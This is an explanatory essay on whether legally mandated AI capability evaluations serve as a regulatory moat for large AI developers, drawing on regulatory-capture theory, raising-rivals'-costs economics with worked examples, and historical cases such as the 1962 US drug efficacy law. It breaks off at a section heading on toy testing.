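# Mandated AI Evaluations as a Regulatory Moat for Large Developers

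## The accusation and the terms needed to judge it

AI developers train general-purpose models that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities could also help a user do serious harm. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have proposed, and in some places passed, rules that require developers to test for such abilities, report the results or let outsiders check the work. Several of the largest developers have publicly supported some of these rules. Critics suspect a commercial motive, because a company that already runs expensive tests loses little when the law requires them, while a smaller rival may be unable to pay for them. On this view, the safety rule is a regulatory moat, meaning a rule that protects a firm from competition because its rivals cannot afford or cannot meet it.

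In this dispute, an incumbent is a developer that already sells leading AI models at large scale, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A challenger is a smaller or newer developer that competes with the incumbents or is trying to. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A mandated evaluation is a capability evaluation or safety audit that the law requires of a developer. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews the developer's own risk assessment.

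Most of these rules exempt small developers by setting a coverage threshold, an amount of training computation, spending or revenue above which the rule applies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that a threshold set to cover today's most advanced models will soon cover a far wider range, including models from smaller firms that might lack the means to comply. Ball also notes that many thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which were among the most advanced of their time but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training.

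### The charge at full strength

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Agencies struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, and even a well-staffed agency cannot easily see how companies use the technology from day to day. Officials therefore ask the companies, and the dominant firms are the obvious choice. These firms tend to present their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or a different technical design will struggle to follow them. Voters seldom object, because each has little at stake compared with a regulated company.

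Dickinson's main example is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, industry lobbyists softened it, and large firms could then absorb the remaining costs more easily than small ones. According to the state attorney general's own impact assessment, small firms were expected to bear a disproportionate share. Dickinson adds that all this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The example is weaker evidence that small competitors left the market, since Dickinson gives a reason to expect them to leave but doesn't count those that did.

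For AI testing, the charge can go beyond cost. Ball observes that the publisher of an open-weight model often cannot monitor how people use it, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards stay in place, because anyone who has the weights can remove them, often with little computing power. If a law required such guarantees, these publishers could not comply at any budget. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, gives a popular version of the charge when it refers to "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

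### Two directions of capture

People who make this accusation usually call it regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve all or part of the regulated industry instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest.

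Regulatory capture can take two forms. An industry may weaken the rules that bind it, through exemptions, delay, lax enforcement or the defeat of a bill. Or part of an industry may strengthen rules because they hurt its rivals more. The moat accusation concerns only the second form, and Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" to mean only that. The two forms call for opposite evidence, so a company that fights a testing bill is unlikely to be using it to build a moat. Still, one company can pursue both forms in the same bill by trimming the clauses that would bind it and leaving those that would bind others.

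In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why firms would want regulation. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can seek cash from the state, control over who enters the market, action against substitute products, or fixed prices. Newcomers will claim a share of any cash, but a barrier to entry keeps them out. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry if it had not had to share the money. He also cited truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

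Some of Stigler's own evidence fits poorly with the accusation against AI incumbents. He found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A coverage threshold that exempts small developers looks like another case of this tendency. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that industries often oppose costly rules and often lose, and that Stigler's data on trucks also fit an innocent explanation: states with long rail hauls may simply have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Most important here, Stigler assumed that private and public interests conflict but did not show it. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) finds the theory weakest at explaining how regulation begins,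 because industries have opposed new rules too often to ignore. That weakness is relevant to rules on AI testing because they are new.

When Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal rules for the government in 1976, he expected companies to welcome an economist who wanted to cut their costs, but found that some were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content with it because it is easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a law. They would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, since they want less competition, not less alcohol.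 Yandle saw rules that prescribe a particular technology, or that treat new plants more strictly than old ones, as clues that bootleggers were involved.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the story to AI and cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The story fits AI imperfectly because Yandle's original groups were separate people with separate motives, whereas a large AI developer may employ both researchers who fear its products and executives who have to sell them. Yandle's clue about details applies better. If an incumbent backs testing in general but insists on a form of test that only its own kind of product can pass, it needs a separate safety reason for insisting on that form.

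### Why AI may be prone to capture, and what experts feared

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and that few authors have described the problem in detail. The argument rests on three features that AI shares with other high-technology industries: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a handful of firms hold most of the resources. Each of these would help an incumbent. Officials who must keep revising a rule have to keep asking companies for advice, and a few rich firms can afford to give it. These are reasons to expect capture, but they leave its direction open. A company that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate a danger to burden its rivals or play one down to escape a rule.

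Wei and colleagues asked people close to the process which of these they saw. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, and supplemented them with news reports, academic research and other public material. The interviewees included one serving and one former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American with a few from Europe. The researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The six most common answers were these:

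| Channel of influence | What it means in practice | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which risks and which kinds of rule officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying through private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing resources that shape university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
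| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |

The counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, not how much policy it changed. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, shifting duties from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models, and attempts to raise computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that the companies were trying to build moats. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had nothing to defend.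 The other thought that talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs costing a billion dollars.

This is useful evidence against treating the moat story as the default, though I would not lean on it heavily.

The sample was small, was not random, and left out company staff, and none of the governments concerned was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The first doubter's reason no longer holds, since the incumbents now sell their models at large scale. The second doubter's reason still applies to competitors that spend on the same scale, but not to a challenger with a far smaller budget or to a publisher of open-weight models facing a requirement that no amount of spending can meet.

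### Motive and effect

Companies sometimes ask for regulation, and the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues disagreed about why. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little more while its competitors have to meet the same standard. These explanations are compatible. An executive can believe that the next model might help someone make a pathogen, support mandatory testing for that reason, and also notice that the tests will hurt a competitor. Evidence that a company would gain from a rule therefore does not show that its safety concerns are insincere, and a rule it sincerely supports can still harm competition.

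A rule can also favour large firms when nobody intended it to. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of government approval for advanced AI, notes that product approval tends to favour larger, older producers even without capture, because firms that submit many products are likely to face shorter waits and a lighter burden of proof. A firm's gain from a rule also does not show that the public lost. Yandle's later article describes how rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The owl got its habitat, and although the timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, lumber prices soared and its quarterly earnings rose 81 percent. The formal model in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) similarly shows that well-designed rules can improve safety and leave both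 the developer of a base model and the company that adapts it better off. That developer and company are business partners, however, so the result does not show how a competing developer would fare.

The accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that allege capture. One of their examples is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and in 2023 promised money to political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". The firm's complaint could be correct even if it serves the firm's investments.

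Because motives are hard to observe and settle little, a case is better judged mainly by four more concrete questions. The first is who favoured the rule. The evidence is what companies said about each draft, both in public and, where records exist, in private. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. The second question is whom the rule covered. A rule that binds only incumbents does little to protect them from small firms, though it may still cover a challenger as it grows.

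The third question is how much compliance cost relative to a firm's size, because an expense that is minor for an incumbent could use up a start-up's funding. Economists have modelled when such a cost leaves the larger firm better off. The last question is whether rivals closed, delayed products, left the market or carried on as before, and whether the rule was the cause. For a bill that never became law, such as California's SB 1047, that question can be answered only with forecasts.

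## How a costly rule can profit the firms that obey it

A rule that costs every firm money can still make some of them richer, because a firm's profit depends on its competitors' costs as well as its own. When competitors' costs rise, they charge more, sell less or close, and other firms can raise prices or take their customers. Economists call this way of profiting "raising rivals' costs," an idea that comes from antitrust law and long predates the dispute about AI. It works only under certain conditions, and a rule can burden small firms heavily without meeting them.

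### Coal wages and product standards

*Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (Williamson, 1968) gave one of the earliest accounts of this effect, using the Pennington case, an American lawsuit in which large coal producers were accused of agreeing with the miners' union on a high wage for the whole industry. The large producers relied on machinery and the small ones on labour, so the same wage increase hurt the small ones more. Suppose a large mine and a small mine each produce coal for $10 a ton, of which wages make up $2 at the large mine and $6 at the small one. A 10 percent wage increase adds 20 cents a ton to the large mine's costs and 60 cents to the small mine's. If the price of coal then rises by 40 cents, the large mine earns 20 cents more on every ton and the small mine 20 cents less.

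Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, built a general theory around such cases and compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until a smaller one gives up. Predatory pricing is a doubtful plan because the large firm loses money in the meantime, often more than its victim since it sells more, and recovers the loss only if the victim leaves and prices can then go up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit as soon as they cut their output, even if none of them ever leaves. It also doesn't need deep reserves, since the measure may cost it very little. One of their examples was regulation, since a compulsory product standard can shut rivals out of the market and still be "virtually costless to the predator".

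These differences make the strategy more credible. A small firm can hope to outlast a large one that is losing money in a price war, but not one that profits from the start. Salop and Scheffman add that cost increases are often irreversible. A statute is harder to withdraw than a discount, so an incumbent would also be stuck with the rule if its own costs turned out higher than expected.

An AI incumbent that already runs capability evaluations resembles the firm that can meet the standard at almost no cost. To profit from the rule, though, it also needs some way to turn its rivals' trouble into revenue.

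### When the price rises by more than the cost

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out when that happens. They divided an industry into two groups of producers, A and B, and asked what a slightly stricter rule does to the profit of each. Take group A. Its profit is its revenue minus its total cost, and the stricter rule changes this in three ways:

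1. The market price rises, so group A earns more on everything it already sells.
2. The rule makes that same output more expensive to produce.
3. Group A adjusts how much it sells. For a small change in the rule this makes no difference to profit, because a competitive firm already expands until its last unit earns only what it costs.

Only the first two effects are left:

change in profit = (quantity sold × rise in price) − rise in the cost of that quantity

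Dividing by the quantity shows that a group gains from a rule only if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the group's average cost.

The price depends on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose group A has 60 percent of the market and group B has 40 percent, and a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit from A and $5 to each unit from B. Weighted by market share, marginal cost rises by $2.60. If buyers and sellers respond equally strongly to price, the price rises by about half of that, or $1.30. Group A then gains 30 cents a unit and group B loses $3.70. But if buyers are three times as responsive as sellers, the price rises by only 65 cents, and group A loses 35 cents a unit even though the rule hurts its rivals far more.

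Showing that a rule burdens small firms more than large ones therefore establishes only half of the moat accusation. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed a similar two-step test for antitrust courts, which they thought often confused harm to competitors with harm to competition. A court should first ask whether a firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its rivals' costs, and then whether this lets the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. They expected few claims to pass both steps. They were writing about contracts between firms and their suppliers, but the same test applies when the extra cost comes from a law.

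Salop and colleagues used their condition as a test of motive. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring its supporters a profit, then rent-seeking, the pursuit of profit through political favours, cannot explain their support. The test can rule out rent-seeking but cannot prove it. Nor does it show whether a rule is good policy, since a rule that passes might still correct a market failure and one that fails might still be bad policy. Very little testing had been done, and they admitted that there was "little determinative empirical evidence" of rent-seeking as the sole explanation for rules on, for example, pollution or food and drug safety.

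### Why a fixed cost has to remove a competitor

Wages add to the cost of every ton of coal, but testing an AI model is different. Running a given set of tests on a model costs about the same whether it later has a thousand users or a hundred million. This makes testing mostly a fixed compliance cost, a cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with sales and so weighs more on small firms. (How large it is in practice is a matter for a later section.)

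A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer. As long as the same firms stay in the market, they have no reason to raise their prices. Average cost therefore rises while the price stays the same, so by the condition above, every firm loses.

*Rent Increasing Costs* (Langenfeld and Morris, 1990) makes this contrast explicit for a group of identical firms. In its numerical example, 76 firms sell at a price of 62 and make no profit beyond a normal return. If the group adopts restrictions that make each firm's additional units more expensive to produce, output falls, the price rises to 75 and each firm earns a profit of about 11. The gain is temporary because it attracts new firms until profits return to zero. With the number of firms unchanged, the group always prefers lower fixed costs, so raising them does not bring even a temporary gain.

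The result reverses when the cost drives a firm out or keeps one from entering. Hviid and Olczak (2015) proved this for a wide range of markets with few sellers in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*. Their basic model has identical firms and free entry, and each firm pays a fixed cost F that it can avoid by leaving. When n firms compete, each earns π(n) before fixed costs. The market has room for n firms, and one of them can raise everyone's fixed cost by the same amount, for example by lobbying for a rule.

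Their first proposition requires π to be convex, which here means that each additional competitor reduces the others' earnings by less than the previous one did. In that case a firm profits from raising fixed costs just enough to push out one competitor, provided that it stays in the market itself. The proof has four steps:

1. There is no room for another firm, so F must be at least π(n+1), which is what each firm would earn if one more entered. Each firm's profit today, π(n) − F, is therefore at most π(n) − π(n+1).
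2. Now raise the fixed cost from F to π(n). With n firms in the market, each would only break even. Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm which can only break even does not produce, so one leaves.
3. Each remaining firm earns π(n−1) and pays π(n), which leaves it with π(n−1) − π(n).
4. Because π is convex, this is more than π(n) − π(n+1), and so more than the firm's profit today.

Most standard models of competition among a few firms have this convex shape. A second seller takes half of a monopolist's customers and also forces prices down, whereas a tenth seller changes little for the other nine. The proposition also holds only if the initial fixed cost is positive. Otherwise the market could hold any number of firms, and removing one competitor would achieve nothing. AI developers easily meet this condition because training a leading model is very expensive, even before it has any customers.

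The proof does not require the firm's own costs to rise by less than its rivals' costs. The firm pays the new cost once and gets a larger share of a market with higher prices. If the added profit exceeds the cost, the firm gains even if its rivals paid just as much. Hviid and Olczak find that the firm may even pay more than its rivals and still gain, which is usually impossible when a rule raises costs per unit. So a company cannot answer the moat accusation merely by pointing out that the rule costs it as much as it costs its rivals.

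### Three developers and a testing rule

Suppose that AI developers compete by choosing how much to sell, and that each of n firms earns 3,600/(n+1)² million dollars before fixed costs. With three firms each earns 225 million, with two 400 million and with one 900 million. The fixed cost is 200 million. Three firms fit, each with a net profit of 25 million, while a fourth would reduce everyone's earnings to 144 million and could not cover its costs. The effect of a testing rule then depends on its price and on whom it covers:

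| Cost of the rule to each covered firm ($ million) | Firms left | Net profit of each firm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 25 |
| 10, all covered | 3 | 15 |
| 10, third firm exempt | 3 | 15 if covered, 25 if exempt |
| 30, all covered | 2 | 170 |
| 180, all covered | 2 | 20 |
| 210, all covered | 1 | 490 |

The rule that costs each firm 10 million drives nobody out, so each firm's profit falls by 10 million. A rule that costs each firm 30 million would leave all three losing 5 million each. One would then leave, and the other two would each earn 400 million, pay 230 million and keep 170 million, almost seven times their profit before the rule.

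A more expensive rule does not always benefit the surviving firms. At a cost of 180 million, two firms still remain, but complying costs them more than they gained when the third firm left. Above 200 million, a second firm leaves and the last one has a monopoly. Hviid and Olczak show that a firm free to choose the cost would raise it until only one firm remained.

Customers pay for much of this gain. The earnings formula fits a market with a straight-line demand curve and constant marginal cost. In such a market, going from three firms to two cuts total output by 11 percent and raises the margin between price and marginal cost by a third. Customers lose benefits worth about $212 million. Any safety benefit from the tests would have to be weighed against that loss.

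If the third firm is exempt, as small developers are under most AI rules, the two covered firms bear the cost of the 10 million rule alone. They get nothing in return, because the competitor whose exit would have repaid them has no reason to leave. The exemption would hurt them more under the 30 million rule. With three firms in the market, each covered firm would lose 5 million while the exempt firm still made 25 million, so one of the covered firms would have to leave.

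Fixed costs therefore create a moat only if they are high enough to push out the marginal firm, the one that can barely afford to stay, and the rule's coverage threshold is low enough to include that firm. Both the cost and the threshold can change after a law passes, and Ball expects computing thresholds to reach smaller firms before long.

An exemption might still help the covered firms in one way. A challenger just below the threshold may choose to stay small if one more sale or one larger training run would subject it to the full cost of the rule. It would still compete with the incumbents, but would limit its growth. The three-firm example does not capture this effect because its firms differ only in whether the rule covers them.

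### Which firm leaves

The three firms in the example are identical, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which one leaves. Hviid and Olczak assume that the firm behind the rule stays. They argue that a firm planning to leave would not have bothered to raise everyone's costs, so its rivals should conclude that it means to stay, and one of them should leave instead. It is still uncertain which rival that will be. The argument is also weaker for a public law with many supporters than for an action that one firm visibly takes alone.

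*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) avoids the problem by letting firms differ in productivity. When a rule raises every firm's fixed costs, the least productive firms close and their customers move to the survivors. Large firms gain more from this than the rule costs them, but smaller survivors do not. In the simplest version, where the rule costs every firm the same, the paper's result implies that a firm gains only if its sales are above the average of the surviving firms. A rule that raises only marginal costs, and by the same proportion for every firm, leaves profits unchanged, so no firm lobbies for it. This model divides firms more sharply than the three-firm example does. If the moat accusation is right, large firms should favour rules with high fixed costs and small firms should oppose them.

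Macedoni and Weinberger tested the prediction on American lobbying disclosures, which supply some of the evidence that was missing in 1984. In a 2026 account of the work, they describe labelling a sample of reports by hand and training an algorithm to classify the rest, with 86 to 87 percent accuracy. Across more than 20,000 reports, a firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than a firm at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The link was stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. It remained after they accounted for research spending, lobbying budgets and ratings of social responsibility. Their leading example is the 2009 tobacco law, which Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported and its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed.

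This is good evidence that size and support for regulation go together, but weaker evidence about motive, because lobbying reports give a firm's position and not its reasons. The data also cover only companies with public accounts, so a "small" firm here is a smaller listed company, not a start-up. But among firms of a given size, Macedoni and Weinberger found that those with heavy debts and equipment that was hard to put to other uses tended to oppose stricter rules, while those whose value lay in intellectual property were more favourable. AI incumbents have valuable intellectual property and also spend enormous sums on computing, so it is not clear from this finding which side they would take.

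The timing of a firm's exit matters as much as which firm exits. In the example, a firm that leaves saves its 200 million dollars of fixed cost, but a developer that has already trained its model cannot get that money back. If it stayed, it would earn 225 million and pay 30 million for the tests, which is far better than closing. The rule would affect whether it stays only when it had to decide whether to pay for the next model.

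Salop and colleagues argue that keeping out entrants is a "better buy" for an incumbent than weakening established competitors, who have more to lose and will fight harder. Newcomers have not yet spent the money and can decide not to start. Ryan's 2012 study of American cement plants, as summarised in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), fits this view, since environmental rules raised the cost of entry and established firms benefited. An AI moat might therefore cause few closures. Its main effect could be on companies that never form, or that stop training large models of their own.

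### Safer products and the price of lobbying

A costly rule may also improve the product and make people want more of it. Salop and colleagues set this possibility aside in a footnote, but it is central for safety tests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These businesses value a safer model, so its provider can charge them more for access.

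A small increase in demand can be enough to make the rule profitable for the firms that obey it. If mandatory testing raised every developer's earnings before fixed costs by 5 percent, each of the three firms in the example would earn about 236 million dollars. After paying 10 million for the tests and covering its other fixed costs, each would keep about 26 million, slightly more than without the rule, even though no firm had left the market. All three could then support the law for commercial reasons unrelated to a moat.

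A developer whose customers pay for safety could test voluntarily, so this explanation also needs a reason for a law. Customers may be unable to tell careful testing from testing done for show, or an accident at one company might scare customers away from all of them. If neither applies, higher demand explains why a firm runs tests but not why it wants to force its competitors to run them.

Lobbying for a rule also costs money. Salop and colleagues treated rulemaking as an auction in which the firms that would gain from a rule bid against those that would lose. The bids can be campaign contributions, legal work and expert reports, or a believable threat to spend on them. Suppose one version of a rule brings its supporters 100 and costs their rivals 80, while another brings 90 and costs the rivals 50. If the supporters can win merely by threatening to outspend their rivals, they choose the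 first version. If they have to pay as much as their rivals stand to lose, the first version leaves them 20 and the second 40, so they choose the second. Supporters who have to pay this much want the largest gap between their own gain and their rivals' loss, which again favours rules that fall on marginal firms and on companies that do not exist yet.

Such an auction would be lopsided in the three-developer example, because the 30 million dollar rule brings the two survivors 290 million in extra profit between them and costs the departing firm only the 25 million it used to make. But each survivor gains 145 million whether or not it helps pay for the campaign, so each would like the other to pay. Salop and colleagues assumed that producers would not have this problem and that consumers could not take part at all. AI policy has more bidders, including investors in challengers, who can pay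 for their own campaign, as Andreessen Horowitz promised to do in 2023. Their stake is the future value of the companies they back, which may be far larger than one year's profit.

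## Earlier cases in drug trials, toy testing and data protection

If a fixed compliance cost benefits large firms only when it removes competitors, a moat should cause rivals to close, drop products or never start. Three older rules have been in force long enough to check for these effects. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs work. In 2008 it ordered makers of children's products to test them in approved laboratories. In 2018 the European Union began to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what companies may do with personal data.

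These cases also show that a firm can gain a moat with or without seeking one, a distinction that people who accuse firms of moat-building often miss. Some firms lobby for a rule, or for a clause in one, because they expect it to hurt their rivals. Others oppose a rule or never request it, but it happens to hurt their rivals more than it hurts them. The profit may be the same either way, but the record of who asked for what can sometimes show which happened.

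### Proof that a drug works

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had 180 days to reject it. The 1962 amendments also required evidence that the drug did what its maker claimed. They removed the time limit, barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

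The industry fought the bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating drug prices in December 1959, and labour leaders and consumer groups supported reform. According to *Allied Against Reform*, Tobbell's history of the industry's ties with physicians, the bill had almost no chance of passing until news of thalidomide arrived from Europe, where thousands of women who had taken the drug in pregnancy had babies with severely shortened limbs. At hearings that June, Theodore Klumpp, a board member of the drug makers' trade association, argued that the FDA "should not be the arbiter" when qualified scientists disagreed about a drug. The Cry Wolf Project, an archive of industry warnings about proposed laws, reproduces his testimony and a warning from the association's chairman that delaying a lifesaving drug could lead to deaths.

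Tobbell describes how, after losing that vote, the industry allied itself with academic physicians and the American Medical Association, who also disliked government oversight of medicine, and set up an expert board to advise officials. The alliance held off proposals to shorten drug patents, to make doctors prescribe by generic name and to put the government in charge of all drug testing. This is the kind of regulatory capture that weakens rules. Because a trade association speaks for all its members, its testimony does not show whether the largest companies privately minded the law less than the small ones did.

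The best-known estimate of what the law did comes from Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman built a forecast of what would have happened without it:

1. He assumed that companies develop new drugs in response to the size of the market they expect, and measured this by recent prescription sales and spending on doctors.
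2. He fitted this relationship to the years 1948 to 1962, where it explained about 80 percent of the variation in new drugs.
3. He then entered the figures for later years. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies actually introduced.

Peltzman concluded that the law accounted for the entire decline. He also estimated that it had doubled the research cost of each new drug, adding $5 million to $10 million, or roughly a year's sales of a fairly successful one, and had delayed the first income by at least two years. Companies responded by favoring drugs with larger markets. The average treatment category that gained an important new drug made up 1.82 percent of all prescriptions before the law and 3.49 percent afterwards. This is what one would expect if much of the added cost was fixed, because when trials cost about the same for every drug, a company has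 most reason to abandon the ones with few buyers.

Peltzman did not break these results down by company size. He found that the law had not hurt producers as a whole, but he thought it was hard to explain as a disguised cartel. An average effect close to zero is still consistent with large gains for some companies and large losses for others.

### Large and small drug companies

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon looked at which companies were still introducing new drugs. They valued each drug by its sales in its first three full years on the market, so a major treatment counted for more than a minor one.

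| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Early sales of all new drugs ($ million) | 1,220 | 739 | 727 |
| Share of those early sales held by the four largest companies (%) | 24.0 | 25.0 | 48.7 |
| Share of all drug sales held by the four largest companies (%) | 26.5 | 24.0 | 26.1 |

With only a third as many new drugs, fewer companies would have had one even if chance alone had decided which drugs survived, so the fall from 51 innovating companies to 23 is weaker evidence than the sales figures. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives the four largest companies about $293 million in sales from their new drugs in the first period and $354 million in the last. The figure for all the other companies together fell 60 percent, from $927 million to $373 million. Grabowski and Vernon mention no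 correction for inflation, so the largest companies may not have gained in real terms, but their competitors clearly lost a great deal.

This divergence took years to appear. In the period that includes the law's passage, new-drug sales fell by 37 percent at the four largest companies and by 40 percent at the others, so a count made in 1966 would have shown that the law hurt large and small companies about equally. The largest companies' share of *all* drug sales hardly changed. They had taken over much of the innovation, but old drugs still dominated the market, so any gain in overall market share would have come later.

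Large companies had an advantage partly because they could sell a drug in countries with looser rules while the FDA was still considering it, and could screen candidates overseas before paying for American trials. Two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain in 1960–62 had reached American patients first, but by 1972–74 about two-thirds reached American patients later than British ones or had not reached them at all. A small company could license its drug to a foreign partner instead, but Grabowski and Vernon thought that finding and negotiating with one was costly.

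*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) is the most direct test of whether FDA regulation affected small and large drug companies differently. Thomas measured company size by research spending and used productivity trends in the United Kingdom to separate the effect of FDA regulation from other changes in drug research. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". At the largest companies, productivity fell only moderately, and sales gained from reduced competition more than made up for the decline.

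The British comparison matters because drug research was becoming harder everywhere. In earlier work with Grabowski and Vernon, Thomas had found that new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also fell threefold in Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. They attributed only the difference between the two countries to American regulation, which they estimated had increased the cost of a new drug 2.3-fold. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, consider this estimate cautious because British companies also sold to Americans and so were affected by the American rules. Even so, the comparison makes Peltzman's claim that the law explained the whole decline look too strong.

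Beckman, who interviewed executives at eight drug companies, found that, at least between 1963 and 1967, the law had no observable effect on the number of new drugs, which was already falling. It had dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's formula accounts for that drop but then predicts a recovery, which never came. I find the case for a real effect persuasive mainly because the British comparison supports it using a different method.

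### What patients got in return

The law was meant to keep people from paying for drugs that did not work, and Peltzman tried to measure whether it had. He reasoned that patients and doctors would have abandoned many new drugs after a few years of use if exaggerated claims had fooled them before 1962. But new drugs from 1960–62 held 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman therefore concluded that the law saved little on useless drugs, much less than the value of the drugs that never appeared. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions each year.

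This argument is weak because it assumes that four years of ordinary use reveals whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment and others decline despite effective treatment, so a doctor can prescribe an ineffective drug for years without noticing. Danzon and Keuffel say that the risks and benefits of drugs can be known only through controlled studies of large groups of patients, which is the main argument for requiring such studies. If they are right, steady sales show little more than that doctors kept believing in a drug.

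Some of Peltzman's own data also seem more favorable to the law than his conclusion is. Using the American Medical Association's drug reviews and a deliberately broad standard, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful, either because nobody had shown that they worked or because they were no better than an alternative. For 1964–70 he classed 9 of 94 that way. The doubtful share fell from 20 percent to just under 10, although with so few drugs he could not rule out chance.

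He left drug safety to a separate study. Danzon and Keuffel add that companies later expanded their efficacy trials to detect rare or slowly accumulating harms. They also argue that the information from trials has become more valuable as the number of drugs has grown and as insurance has given patients less reason to avoid ineffective ones. They conclude that the case for minimum standards of safety and efficacy remains strong, but note that far fewer studies have measured the benefits of drug regulation than its costs. As a result, there is better evidence that the 1962 law favoured large companies than that it left the public worse off.

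### How a regulator can favour large firms unintentionally

The largest drug companies thus appear to have gained a moat from regulation that their own trade association had tried to stop. One reason may be that product approval tends to favour larger, older producers even without regulatory capture, as noted earlier. Using a model of a neutral drug regulator, Carpenter attributes this partly to the agency's familiarity with established firms and partly to pressure from consumers.

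If large companies' advantage comes from how an agency works, changing the agency can remove it. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs and use the money to hire reviewers. Olson, cited by Danzon and Keuffel, found that a company's characteristics were related to how long it waited for a decision before the change, but not afterwards. Congress later reduced the fees for smaller companies. These changes didn't make trials cheaper, but Olson's finding suggests that some of the burden on small firms came from an overstretched regulator rather than the standard of proof.

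The moat was also temporary. Danzon and Keuffel report that thousands of small firms entered the industry in roughly the two decades before they wrote. Someone judging the 1962 law by the 1971 figures would have struggled to predict this.

### Testing toys after the recalls of 2007

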